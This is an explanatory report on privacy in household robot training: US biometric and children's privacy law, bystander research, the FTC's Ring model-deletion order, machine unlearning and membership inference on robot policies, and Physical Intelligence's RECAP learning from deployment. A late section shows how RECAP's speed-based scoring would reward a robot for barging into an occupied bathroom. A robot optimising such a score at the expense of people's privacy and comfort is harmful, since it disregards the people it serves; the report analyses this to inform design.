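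Individuals can sue under the Act, which makes it unusually powerful for an American privacy law. They do not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. The Illinois Supreme Court decided this in 2019, in a case about a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass without a release signed by his mother. The parents of the seven-year-old could bring the same kind of claim if the robot scanned his face. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2024, Illinois limited these claims to one payment per person instead of one per scan, but a maker whose robots had negligently scanned 20,000 guests could still owe $20 million.

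The conversation falls under the state's eavesdropping law, which forbids secretly recording a private conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. If the robot announces that it is recording, or shows it in a way that guests understand, the maker has a good defence that the recording was not secret. A guest who knows that the robot can hear commands, but not that it stores what people say at dinner, can argue that the recording was concealed from her. Tau avoids this problem by disabling its robots' microphones.

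Another Illinois law prohibits filming people without their consent in their own homes or in places such as toilets and changing rooms. It appears to protect a flatmate better than a dinner guest, because the guest is in somebody else's home.

US federal law adds little protection. America's health privacy law applies to organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers, so it would not cover a robot maker that films the guest taking her pills. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) found in *Is it always watching?* that people expected this law to protect what a home robot learns about their health. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Bell and colleagues point out that it usually does so after the harm has occurred.

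### Why American children's privacy rules may miss a visiting child

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. That information includes pictures of the child and recordings of the child's voice, so the law might cover the schoolfriend.

The Act may not apply to a child recorded by a household robot. It covers services aimed at children, and other services only if the company actually knows that it is collecting a child's information. A robot sold to adults for housework is not aimed at children. Its maker could say that it never knew about a boy who came to dinner once, although this would be less convincing if its own software had labelled him as a child.

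The other reason is that the Act covers information collected *from* children. Bell and colleagues note that it does not regulate information collected *about* them, and that a household robot's sensors could gather a great deal of this. If the boy asks the robot to fetch a ball, the maker has arguably collected his voice from him. If he plays on the floor while it clears the table, the maker may have collected only video about him. The Act would then give less protection to video he does not know about than to a request he chose to make.

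Even when the Act applies, companies usually ask the parent who set up the account for consent. The host can consent for her daughter but not for somebody else's son. To be legally safe in all three cities, a maker could delete any recording in which its software detects a child, as Hub Labs tries to do, unless the child's own parents have agreed.

### What bystanders want

Researchers know more about what owners want from home robots than about what guests want. In March and April 2024, Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans online who owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. They showed participants a description of a social robot, based on five models sold on Amazon, and asked how they would feel about it in seven situations, such as buying it for a child or sharing it with a household. They told participants that the robot was a real product so that they would take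 it seriously. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview.

Most participants had little or no concern about buying such a robot for themselves, but most were concerned about buying one for a child. One mother thought of her daughter getting changed in front of it. A father wanted the robot to ask "are you okay with using your kid's image" before it used a picture. Only a few participants named bystanders as their main worry in a shared home. Another participant asked how much privacy people give up by "just being in the environment with that robot", which is the situation guests are in.

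The study had 19 participants, so it can show what kinds of worries exist but not how common they are. It also describes guests from the owner's point of view. One participant worried that house guests might get into the robot's data. To delete a recording, guests need some access to the robot or its app, and owners like her would want to lock them out.

In *Privacy Perceptions and Designs of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (2019), Yaxing Yao and colleagues asked 18 people to imagine themselves as bystanders and to design privacy controls. Participants' views depended on how long they would stay, how well they knew the owner and what seemed normal in that kind of home. This fits Nissenbaum's theory. It also suggests that a single rule for all visitors would suit few of them, since a friend at dinner might accept a camera that a lodger would find intolerable.

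People who work in other people's homes are in a weaker position than guests, because a nanny who dislikes the robot would have to leave her job to avoid it, while a dinner guest can just leave early. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, reviews earlier research and concludes that bystanders often do not know devices are present, and that social and economic pressures make it hard for them to insist on their preferences. It adds that domestic workers are frequently exposed to such devices without any authority over them.

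### Lights, guest modes and deletion

Lights are the most common suggestion. Some of Bell and colleagues' participants wanted a visual or audible signal whenever the robot was collecting data, and the IAPP guidance recommends lights that show whether the camera and microphone are on. But people can miss them. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people noticed the small light beside a laptop's webcam. About 45% noticed it while working on the computer, but only 5% did while sitting in front of it and working on paper. A guest who is eating and talking is more like someone working on paper. A larger signal on the screen worked much better, so a robot would probably need something more conspicuous than a small light.

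Guests also have to understand what the light means. The ring on NEO's head shows that an operator is connected. A guest who sees it unlit might think the robot isn't recording, which would be wrong if 1X also keeps video from when the robot works without an operator. A spoken notice is harder to misunderstand, but people would soon tire of hearing it.

A robot could also turn away from people it isn't serving. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *For You, Not for Everyone*, cite an earlier finding that people worried less about being observed by a robot once it turned its back. In their own experiment, 40 people took a Japanese lesson from a robot tutor while a stranger sat about two metres away. For half, the robot read insulting comments on their work aloud. For the others, it turned away from the stranger and showed the comments silently on its display. The second group rated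 the robot as more aware of privacy, but it was unclear whether they felt less embarrassed.

The experiment concerned what a stranger might overhear, so it provides little evidence about recording. But it shows that people read a robot's movements as a sign of how it treats privacy. This could mislead them, because a robot that turns its head away can still record with wide-angle lenses or wrist cameras. If makers use such gestures, they should make the robot stop filming when it turns away.

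A guest mode would change what the robot records while visitors are present. The robot might use its cameras to move around but store nothing, or it might stay out of the dining room. The robot tutor shows that a machine can switch modes by itself. It learned to recognise its pupil from 50 samples of face and posture, and confirmed that a stranger was present after three consecutive images showed someone else. It processed the images locally and cleared the pupil's profile afterwards. But the stranger always sat in the same place, and the researchers did not record how often detection succeeded. A dinner party with people coming and going would be a much harder test. In Chicago, the maker might also need the guests' written permission before checking their faces this way.

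A manual switch avoids the need for face recognition. When Google introduced a guest mode for its smart speakers in 2021, anyone in the room could turn it on by asking aloud, and the speaker then stopped saving conversations to the owner's account. A robot could work the same way, with training off until the host turned it back on. But someone has to remember to use the switch, and a guest may worry that asking would seem rude. It would be better if the robot used cues such as the host's calendar or a second place setting to ask whether visitors were coming, and stopped recording without further questions if the answer was yes.

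Some of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted simpler measures, such as sensor covers or a physical "kill switch". These are the most reliable remedies because they work whether or not the software detects anyone, but they also prevent the robot from clearing the table. Most hosts could manage without the robot for an evening, but a disabled host who depends on it could not. A mode that works without storing video would be much more useful to her.

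Deletion by guests has the least evidence to support it. A few participants wanted to review and delete what a robot had collected, but they were speaking as owners. A maker could let guests request deletion without recognising their faces. The robot could show a code valid only for the evening of the visit, and a guest who scanned it could ask the maker to remove the footage from those hours. The guest should not be able to watch the footage, because it also shows the host's family. As with deletion at Tau, this works fully only if the request arrives before training.

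The host might lose some useful recordings this way, and a mischievous guest could delete a whole evening. That loss seems acceptable, since the maker has recordings of many other evenings to train on. The schoolfriend is too young to use the code himself, so the host would have to send it to his parents.

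## The Ring order: deleting home video from trained models

A guest can get a video erased after a model has been trained on it, but the model stays in use. American regulators have sometimes made companies delete the model as well. The case closest to home robots is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2023 case against Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of doorbell and home security cameras.

### What Ring did with customers' videos

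According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers often put them in bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. Until September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Until July 2017, they could also download and share them. Some of this access had a business purpose, such as labelling people and objects to train Ring's algorithms.

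In the summer of 2017, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, searching for cameras with names such as "Master Bathroom". A supervisor at first told the woman who reported him that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report further only after noticing that he was watching only "pretty girls". Ring fired him, but it had no technical means of detecting such behaviour, so it cannot know how often it happened. The iRobot leak also came from people who had been given access to the pictures.

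Before December 2017, Ring mentioned in its terms that it could use recordings to improve its products, but not that staff could watch all of them. For a short time after that, customers ticked a box to accept the terms and privacy policy, but the FTC did not regard this as adequate consent. In early 2018, Ring limited its research to publicly posted videos and videos from staff, contractors, and their friends and families who had agreed in writing.

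### What the order covered

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), it paid $5.8 million, most of which went to customers as refunds. It had 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. It had 90 days to delete numerical descriptions of faces from the same period, along with any model or algorithm developed even partly from the annotated recordings. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", but its chief executive would have to explain the reason under oath.

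Until 2043, the order also bars Ring staff from watching newer videos without the customer's express consent, except for a few purposes such as complying with a warrant or preventing harm. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

The duty to delete models had large gaps. It did not apply to models trained only on later recordings, or on footage that no person had annotated. The second gap would matter more for home robots, because software now does much of the labelling, and a teleoperated demonstration hardly needs any, since the operator's commands serve as the labels. A regulator that copied the wording of the Ring order could miss most of a robot maker's training data.

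Ring had to delete only the models that it could reasonably identify as coming from the footage, so a company with poor records might have to delete fewer models. The FTC also prescribed the text of an email to people who had held accounts before February 2018. The email describes employees watching videos without permission, but does not mention training or the deletion of models.

Ring had to delete the models by September 2023, more than five years after it collected the footage. It could use the models until then, and may already have replaced them.

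### Whether regulators still use the remedy

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the legal review site Jotwell. It later did the same to Everalbum, a photo app. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or anything it builds with them. In a passage quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), she based this on the FTC's power to order relief that fits the violation. But Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the vast majority of FTC cases end in settlements, which can include remedies that a court might not order. Judges have therefore had few chances to decide whether the FTC has this power.

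The FTC has recently become more reluctant to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 despite promising to protect their data. The settlement forbids OkCupid to misrepresent what it does with data, but the law firm Venable notes in *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) that the settlement lacks the compliance programme found in many earlier orders. On the day of the settlement, commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options were still available (Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

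Clarifai did delete its models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026, 12 years after it received the photos, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing.

### Why deleting a file does not change the model

During training, each recording changes the model's parameters by a small step:

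θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

L is the model's error on the recording, ∇L is the direction of parameter change that would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Every recording changes the same parameters, and each step starts from the values the previous step produced.

A company can't fully remove a recording's influence from a model by saving each training step and later subtracting the step that recording produced. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the number of centimetres a gripper opens to pick up a mug, and each recording moves it halfway towards the right value for that home. The parameter starts at 0. Home A's mug needs 8 cm, so the parameter moves to 4. Home B's mug needs 4 cm, so the parameter stays at 4. If home A then withdraws, subtracting its step gives 0, but a model trained only on home B would have moved to 2. B's recording had no effect only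 because A's came first, so A's influence extends beyond its own step. A robot policy may have billions of parameters and be trained in many thousands of steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

### Retraining without the recording

The surest method, called exact removal, is to retrain the model from scratch on everything except the withdrawn recordings. Removing one home's recordings this way takes almost as much computation as training the original model.

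Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of exact removal that takes less computation than full retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The company divides its data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. For example, it could divide recordings from 1,000 homes into 20 shards of 50 homes. If one home withdraws, the company retrains only the model for that home's shard, using the remaining 49 homes, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain everything. It can reduce this further by saving copies of each model during training and restarting from the last copy made before the home's data was used.

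The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If 20 homes do so in the same month and are spread randomly, they will affect about 13 shards:

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

The company would then have to repeat nearly two-thirds of its training.

Sharding also suits robots poorly. Each model learns from only 50 homes, about half as many as Physical Intelligence used to get good results in unfamiliar homes. The robot would have to run 20 models for every movement, and combining their predictions can be dangerous. If half the models steer the arm to the left of a glass and half to the right, averaging their predictions steers it into the glass. A company could instead train one large model on data that nobody is likely to withdraw, and use shards only for a smaller amount of household data added at the end. This would cost less, but each shard would still learn from few homes.

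Retraining is harder still when a robot keeps learning from several people. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated robots that three users corrected in turn, then tried to remove one user's influence. Because the users were computer programs, the researchers could rerun everything without that user to see what the robot should have become. When users corrected the robot by taking full control, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order gave the same result, to within the random variation between training runs. Retraining on the same corrections mixed together did not, because it lost the order.

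When users only nudged the robot, no deletion method worked reliably. A nudge blends the user's movement with the robot's own. The removed user had already influenced the robot's movement, so the other users' corrections carried that influence too. The tests used small models in simple simulations, but the same problem could arise in a real household where several people correct one robot.

The experiment also shows that deleting recordings is worthwhile if training continues. One of the removed user's habits, which all the other users opposed, faded to 15% of its original strength when the robot kept reusing that user's old corrections, and to 2% when the researchers deleted them. But to repeat the training in its original order, a company has to keep a detailed log of everyone's corrections, which is itself a privacy risk.

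### Editing the trained model

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step so that the model gets worse at predicting the actions in the withdrawn recordings. This can also make the model worse at everything else.

In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) tested this on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. Gradient ascent suppressed the unwanted behaviour well, but the robot then completed only 40% of its other tasks. Their own method edits selected layers and keeps training on the data to be retained. It matched gradient ascent's score of 93 on their main measure of forgetting, and the robot completed 78% of its other tasks. When they compressed the model to 4-bit precision, as companies may do to run it on a robot's own computer, the forgetting score fell to 88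 and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 5% to 8%. Ranjan and Polyzou say that their method does not guarantee erasure.

Some researchers use "unlearning" mainly to mean removing a behaviour, such as grasping the red cup when told to pick up the blue one. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, uses the term for correcting a recurring fault. A family that withdraws its recordings wants something else, because its videos may show nothing unusual but still reveal a great deal about its home.

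The most informative test so far comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They trained robot policies, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. In 30 of these, the person released the cup in the wrong place, which knocked over the target object. They then tried to remove the effect of those 30 demonstrations from the trained policies, and tested whether the robot behaved as if it had never seen them and whether an auditor could still tell that it had.

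They answered the second question with a score called AUC, which is the chance that the auditor's test rates a random recording from the training set higher than a random one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

| Version of π0.5 | Successes in 20 attempts | Auditor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 2 | 1.000 |
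| Retrained without the 30 | 19 | 0.558 |
| Edited to follow the correct movement where the two kinds diverge | 17 | 1.000 |
| Trained further on the other 100 | 18 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent on the 30 | 8 | 1.000 |

Two of the edits almost completely repaired the robot's behaviour, but all three left the evidence of the 30 demonstrations intact. On a smaller type of policy, gradient ascent sometimes lowered the auditor's score to the level of a retrained model, but it damaged the robot's behaviour. None of the edited models audited matched retraining on both measures. The experiment covered one simple task and, for π0.5, only data added in a final round of training. Even so, a company that claims to have unlearned a family's recordings should have to show more than that its robot works well.

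### What a robot model can reveal

This kind of auditor's test is called membership inference, and it works on robot models partly because they fit their training data closely. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that scores above 90% on a popular set of simulated robot tasks largely reflected rote memorisation. Peng, Li and colleagues used tasks from the same family in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They trained models on half of the demonstrations, then tried to distinguish that half from the rest.

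The tests worked well even without access to the model's internals. They compared the movement OpenVLA produced from a recording's images and instruction with the recorded movement. This gave an AUC of 0.92 from a single moment and 1.00 from a whole demonstration. OpenVLA could also be tested without the recorded movements, because it moved more smoothly when repeating something it had learned. That method worked much less well on another model, π0-FAST, with an AUC of about 0.61.

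These results may overstate the risk for commercial robots. Each model was trained on only about 200 demonstrations, repeated many times. A model trained on several hundred thousand hours of recordings, each repeated only once or twice, will probably memorise less of each, as happens with large language models. Peng and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test first-person video of people, which contains no robot movements to compare.

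Membership inference also requires a copy of the recording, or something very close to it, so a burglar could not use it to find out what a stranger's kitchen looks like. An ex-husband who had kept an old video could check whether his former wife's home was in the training data, but that would tell him little he didn't already know. The test may be more useful to the people in the recordings. A contributor who had asked a company to leave her videos out of its next model could check whether it had done so, if the company gave her or an independent auditor access to the model.

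### Whether a model could reproduce a room

A model that reproduced someone's home or face would be a more serious leak. None of these experiments recovered a picture of a home from a robot policy, and a policy that outputs only movements gives an attacker little information to use. The evidence for this risk comes from other kinds of models.

In *Seeing Through the Weights*, Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied networks that work out a camera's location from its images. They reconstructed the three-dimensional shape of large parts of the places where the networks had been trained, including indoor ones. But unlike a generalist robot policy, those networks are built to store the layout of one particular place.

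Another experiment, *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), reconstructed recognisable faces from models that interpret images and text. Many robot policies are built on such models, so they might inherit the weakness, but this still has to be tested.

The risk is probably greatest for world models, which generate video of what a robot would see if it made a given movement. Companies use them to let robots practise or plan without touching anything. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one on a large collection of human videos. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) extracted training videos from general-purpose video generators, using 500 prompts chosen as likely to trigger memorised material. Given a view of a hallway, a world model might likewise generate the actual living room behind it. Image generators are more likely to memorise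 pictures that recur in their training data, and a robot that works in one kitchen every day films it thousands of times. A maker could test for this before release by prompting the model with the first frame from each home and checking whether the rest of the room appears.

### What European regulators can order

Whether a model can reveal its training data also affects how European law treats the model. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board said that a model's anonymity has to be shown case by case, rejecting some companies' argument that trained models contain no personal data. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Regulators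 should consider how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction, so results like those of Peng and colleagues count against a claim of anonymity.

The board then considered what happens if a company trained its model unlawfully, as the maker in Berlin might have done with the dinner guest's video. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company uses the model, it should first make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully. A robot maker that licenses a model therefore can't ignore where the footage came from.

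If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect that operation. This conflicts with Slaughter's principle, because a company could take footage unlawfully, train a policy that outputs only movements and keep the benefit, although it could still be fined for the training.

Regulators can also order a company to erase data it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. But these powers apply to unlawful training, and withdrawing valid consent does not make earlier training unlawful. A family that withdrew its consent would therefore have to rely on its right to erasure and argue that the model still contains its personal data.

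### When deleting a whole model is justified

The best argument for deleting models is that other penalties may be too small to change what companies do. Ring's $5.8 million payment was a minor expense for a business owned by Amazon. A robot maker that might lose a model trained over many months has a much stronger reason to ask for consent first. Deletion also doesn't require working out how much each recording contributed to the model, which Pathak and Krishna found difficult even in a simulation with only six users.

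Deleting a whole model can be a disproportionate remedy, though. One household's 100 hours would be about one part in 4,000 of GR00T 2's human video. Deleting the model because of that household would also discard what it had learned from everyone who agreed, and would take a working robot away from customers who may depend on it. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate.

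But a company could use the same argument against every household. If it had recorded all 4,000 without permission, each household's recordings would still be a tiny share of the data, and no single complaint would ever justify deletion. Regulators should therefore consider how much of the training data the company obtained improperly, and whether it did so deliberately, rather than how much came from the person who complained. Deletion is reasonable when a company ignored consent across its whole programme, as Ring allegedly did, but excessive when it failed to get a single guest's consent by honest mistake.

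For individual withdrawals, a deadline would work better. Robot makers replace their models often, so a regulator could require them to delete the recordings at once and train the next model without using either the recordings or the old model's parameters. If a company trained a new model this way twice a year, a family's influence would disappear from its current model within about six months, at little extra cost if the company was going to retrain anyway. Tau, which says it cannot "un-train" a model, could at least promise a date by which it will stop using each one.

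## Physical Intelligence's RECAP: how robots learn from their own deployment

A company cannot settle the question of a household's recordings once and for all if the household's robot keeps producing new ones. RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), a training method that Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, uses what robots do after they start work, including their failures. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the results of its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a peer-reviewed version (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) followed in July 2026. The company thinks robots' own experience could become its largest source of data.

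### Why imitation is not enough

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), an article for general readers, explains the company's reasons. A robot that has only copied demonstrations will still make small mistakes. Suppose it tips a mug while loading the dishwasher. Skilled operators rarely tip mugs, so the robot has few examples of what to do next and is more likely to make a second, larger mistake. These errors build on each other until the robot fails to complete the chore.

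The robot therefore needs examples from the situations its own mistakes create. But if it imitated recordings of its attempts, it would learn to repeat the mistakes, so the developers need a way to separate the good actions in a recording from the bad ones.

### How RECAP scores an action

A round of RECAP starts with a robot that has learned a task from demonstrations. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.

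RECAP turns these marks into points. The robot loses one point for every time step, so a slow success loses more points than a quick one. A failed attempt also gets a large penalty at the end. Physical Intelligence then trains a second AI model, the value model, to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many more points the robot will lose. When an attempt is going well, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left, so a value of −40 means about 40 steps to go.

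The value model is necessary because people mark only whole attempts as successes or failures, and the decisive mistake may come long before the failure. A robot that grasps the handle of an espresso machine's coffee filter at the wrong angle will struggle to insert the filter later. A good value model's prediction should drop at the grasp.

The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse things went than the value model predicted:

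A(o_t, a_t) = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, a_t is its action, r is the points for each step, V is the value model's prediction and N is the number of steps the formula looks ahead. Suppose the value is −40 as the gripper closes on a mug. Ten steps later, the robot has lost 10 points and the value is −25:

(−10) + (−25) − (−40) = +5

The robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps. If it had fumbled the mug, the value might have risen only to −38:

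(−10) + (−38) − (−40) = −8

In this case, ten steps produced only two steps' worth of progress. Amin and colleagues set N to 50 when they train on a robot's own attempts. Their robots receive 50 commands a second, so the formula covers about the next second and uses the value model for everything after that.

An action counts as good only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the developers usually set so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts qualifies. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% qualified. An action with a positive advantage could therefore count as bad if many others scored higher.

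Finally, the developers train the policy on all the recordings, good and bad. The training resembles behavioural cloning with one extra input, the label I:

θ* = arg max_θ Σ log p_θ(a | o, ℓ, I)

The label is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot is working, its software always enters the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that carried that label in training. The developers can then collect new attempts with the improved policy and repeat the process.

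### Corrections count as good whatever their score

RECAP makes an exception for human corrections by labelling them all good, even where the value model would have produced an advantage of −8. In 2025, Amin and colleagues called this reasonable, assuming that human experts always make good corrections. In the later version, they acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can be disruptive, but they keep the rule so that the policy treats corrections as examples to follow.

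RECAP labels an operator's correction good even if it is hasty or careless. Suppose an operator near the end of a shift frees a stuck mug by yanking the dishwasher rack. The yank becomes one of the actions the policy learns to produce. One such correction among hundreds will usually make little difference. But operators take over when something has gone wrong, and for an unusual problem there may be hardly any good examples. A careless correction could then have far more influence than its share of the data suggests.

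Operators may have a chance to prevent this. Amin and colleagues describe interventions "saved by the teleoperator", which suggests that operators choose the corrections to keep. An operator could discard a correction that is clumsy or shows a guest. For this to work, the company would have to give operators time to review their corrections and avoid paying them by the number they save.

Developers could also score corrections by their results, as *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Its method treats a correction like any other action and gives it credit only if it helps the attempt succeed. A correction that broke the mug would score badly if a broken mug counted as a failure. The yank would still score well if the mug ended up in the rack.

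### What the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on robots with two arms and three cameras. Each task had its own time limit, definition of success, and specialist version of the model.

| Task | What counted as success | Attempts collected |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 per round, none with corrections |
| Varied laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with |
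| Double espresso | All steps within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 414 without corrections, 429 with |
| Cardboard boxes | Box folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, per round |

On varied laundry and espresso, the final models completed more than twice as many tasks an hour as versions that had learned each task from demonstrations but not from the robot's own attempts, and they failed about half as often. The final models succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, where success was already high, two rounds of RECAP raised the number completed per hour by 50%. Box assembly slowed down after the first round, then doubled in speed after the second.

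The robots also worked for long stretches. One folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and another assembled boxes in a factory that used them for packaging. Physical Intelligence reports 50 items of laundry and 59 chocolate boxes. According to the paper, a third robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but the company's article gives its hours as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. Neither account explains the difference.

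These results are impressive for late 2025, but they are better evidence about repetitive work in one place than about housework in general. Folding shirts at a table is much easier to score than tidying a living room, where people disagree about when the job is done.

### Learning across a fleet

In 2026, other developers extended the idea to many robots sharing one model. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four were restocking groceries, and the other four were making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes. They tested each method for four hours, during which the fleet produced about 60 hours of recordings. With their own method, every robot received an updated model after every 50 training steps, while the robots kept working.

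Their method scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.85 for their own version of RECAP and 0.76 for imitation alone. On the four longer tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for RECAP. Evaluators on these longer tasks gave half a point for a step that the robot did imperfectly or on a second try, so the scores are not success rates.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes a larger fleet that needed less human help. The robots first learned from demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked attempts as successes or failures, reset the scene and watched for danger. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. Training then concentrated on what the successful robots had done around those moments.

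In the largest test, 96 robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, making 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours on one day. The researchers then tested the resulting model 120 times on two robots that had not contributed any data. It succeeded 98.3% of the time, up from 79.2% before the fleet's practice. Six people operating the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time. Final success rates across the study's five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%.

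More robots generally helped, but a fleet of 16 reached only 86.7% on phone packing, and training with eight robots left the model worse than when it started on two of the tasks. Each robot practised for the same time, so the larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The comparison with RECAP, which reached 75% on phone packing, is also inconclusive because the researchers ran only one round of RECAP.

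An AgiBot executive made a bolder claim about factory work, telling a forum in July 2026 that the company's robots had reached 99.99% success on an electronics production line, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. That figure means little without the number of attempts and the definition of success.

### Who decides what counts as success

Developers write the definition of success, and the annotators they hire apply it. One RECAP experiment shows how much power this gives developers. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier model to fold it wrongly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. They say it learned this without corrections, although an appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test. With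 or without corrections, a stricter definition of success and about 1,200 attempts were enough to change a specific habit.

A household might care about quite different things. RECAP's points reward speed and completion, and leave out privacy, courtesy and care unless someone adds them. Suppose a robot goes to collect towels from the bathroom and stops at the door because someone is inside. In one second of waiting it loses 50 points, and the value model still predicts the same number of steps to the end:

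(−50) + V − V = −50

RECAP would almost certainly label the waiting as bad. If the robot walked in, took the towels and left, it would score well, even if the person inside complained loudly. It also wouldn't lose points for waking a baby or pointing its cameras at a bank statement.

Annotators already judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which developers combine into one score, so developers could add a question about whether the robot disturbed anyone. But someone would then have to check the recordings for people in bathrooms, which would itself invade their privacy. For the most serious cases, it would be better to give the robot a fixed rule, such as never opening a closed bathroom door, and to use scores only for skill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, which does not explicitly model safety.

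Householders could also mark the attempts themselves. They know whether the robot was rude or rough, and the company would not need to show the video to a stranger. But households want different things, and a shared model would blend their preferences. On matters of taste, such as how to fold a shirt, a company could use a family's marks only for that family's own robot.

### What an operator can see and control

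An operator who corrects a robot can see immediately whether the correction worked, but not how it will affect the next model. RECAP combines the correction with hundreds of other recordings for training, and the developers then measure success and speed on the task as a whole. To isolate the effect of one correction, they would have to train the model again without it. Amin and colleagues report that a round of training takes about 200 GPU-hours on average (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Repeating the training for each of the 287 varied-laundry attempts with corrections would take about 57,000 GPU-hours.

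An easier check would be to recreate the situation that led to the correction and watch what the new model does. This would show whether the robot had learned the intended lesson, but not whether its behaviour had changed in other situations.

Developers can plot the value model's predictions over the course of an attempt, which gives people some insight that plain imitation does not. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, the line falls when the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt. If operators could see these plots, they might notice that the scoring penalised a robot for waiting politely. But the plots only show how RECAP scored a recording, and the policy may have learned something different from that recording. Wang and colleagues' frequent updates would also leave no time for a person to examine and approve each new model.

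### Whether corrections amount to human control

Physical Intelligence compares corrections to coaching, in which a teacher demonstrates a skill, then watches the pupil try it and steps in when something goes wrong. There is a good case that this keeps people in charge. The operator decides when the robot is making a mistake and shows it what to do instead, in the situation where it needs help. RECAP always labels these corrections good, whatever the value model estimates. Corrections guide the robot much more directly than video its maker bought from a broker.

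But a correction specifies only one movement in one situation. An operator who lifts a mug by its handle does not decide whether the robot will do the same with a hot pan, or with a mug that someone is still holding. Training determines how the robot generalizes from the correction, and nobody chooses that directly.

The robots did much of their learning without corrections. The T-shirt robots received none and still became 50% faster. Amin and colleagues say that corrections are useful mainly for large mistakes, and they found that the model did worse on the T-shirt task when they left the robot's own attempts out of the training. In the 96-robot test, people contributed directly to the training data only by marking each attempt as a success or failure. If more developers adopt methods like that one, the comparison with coaching will fit less well.

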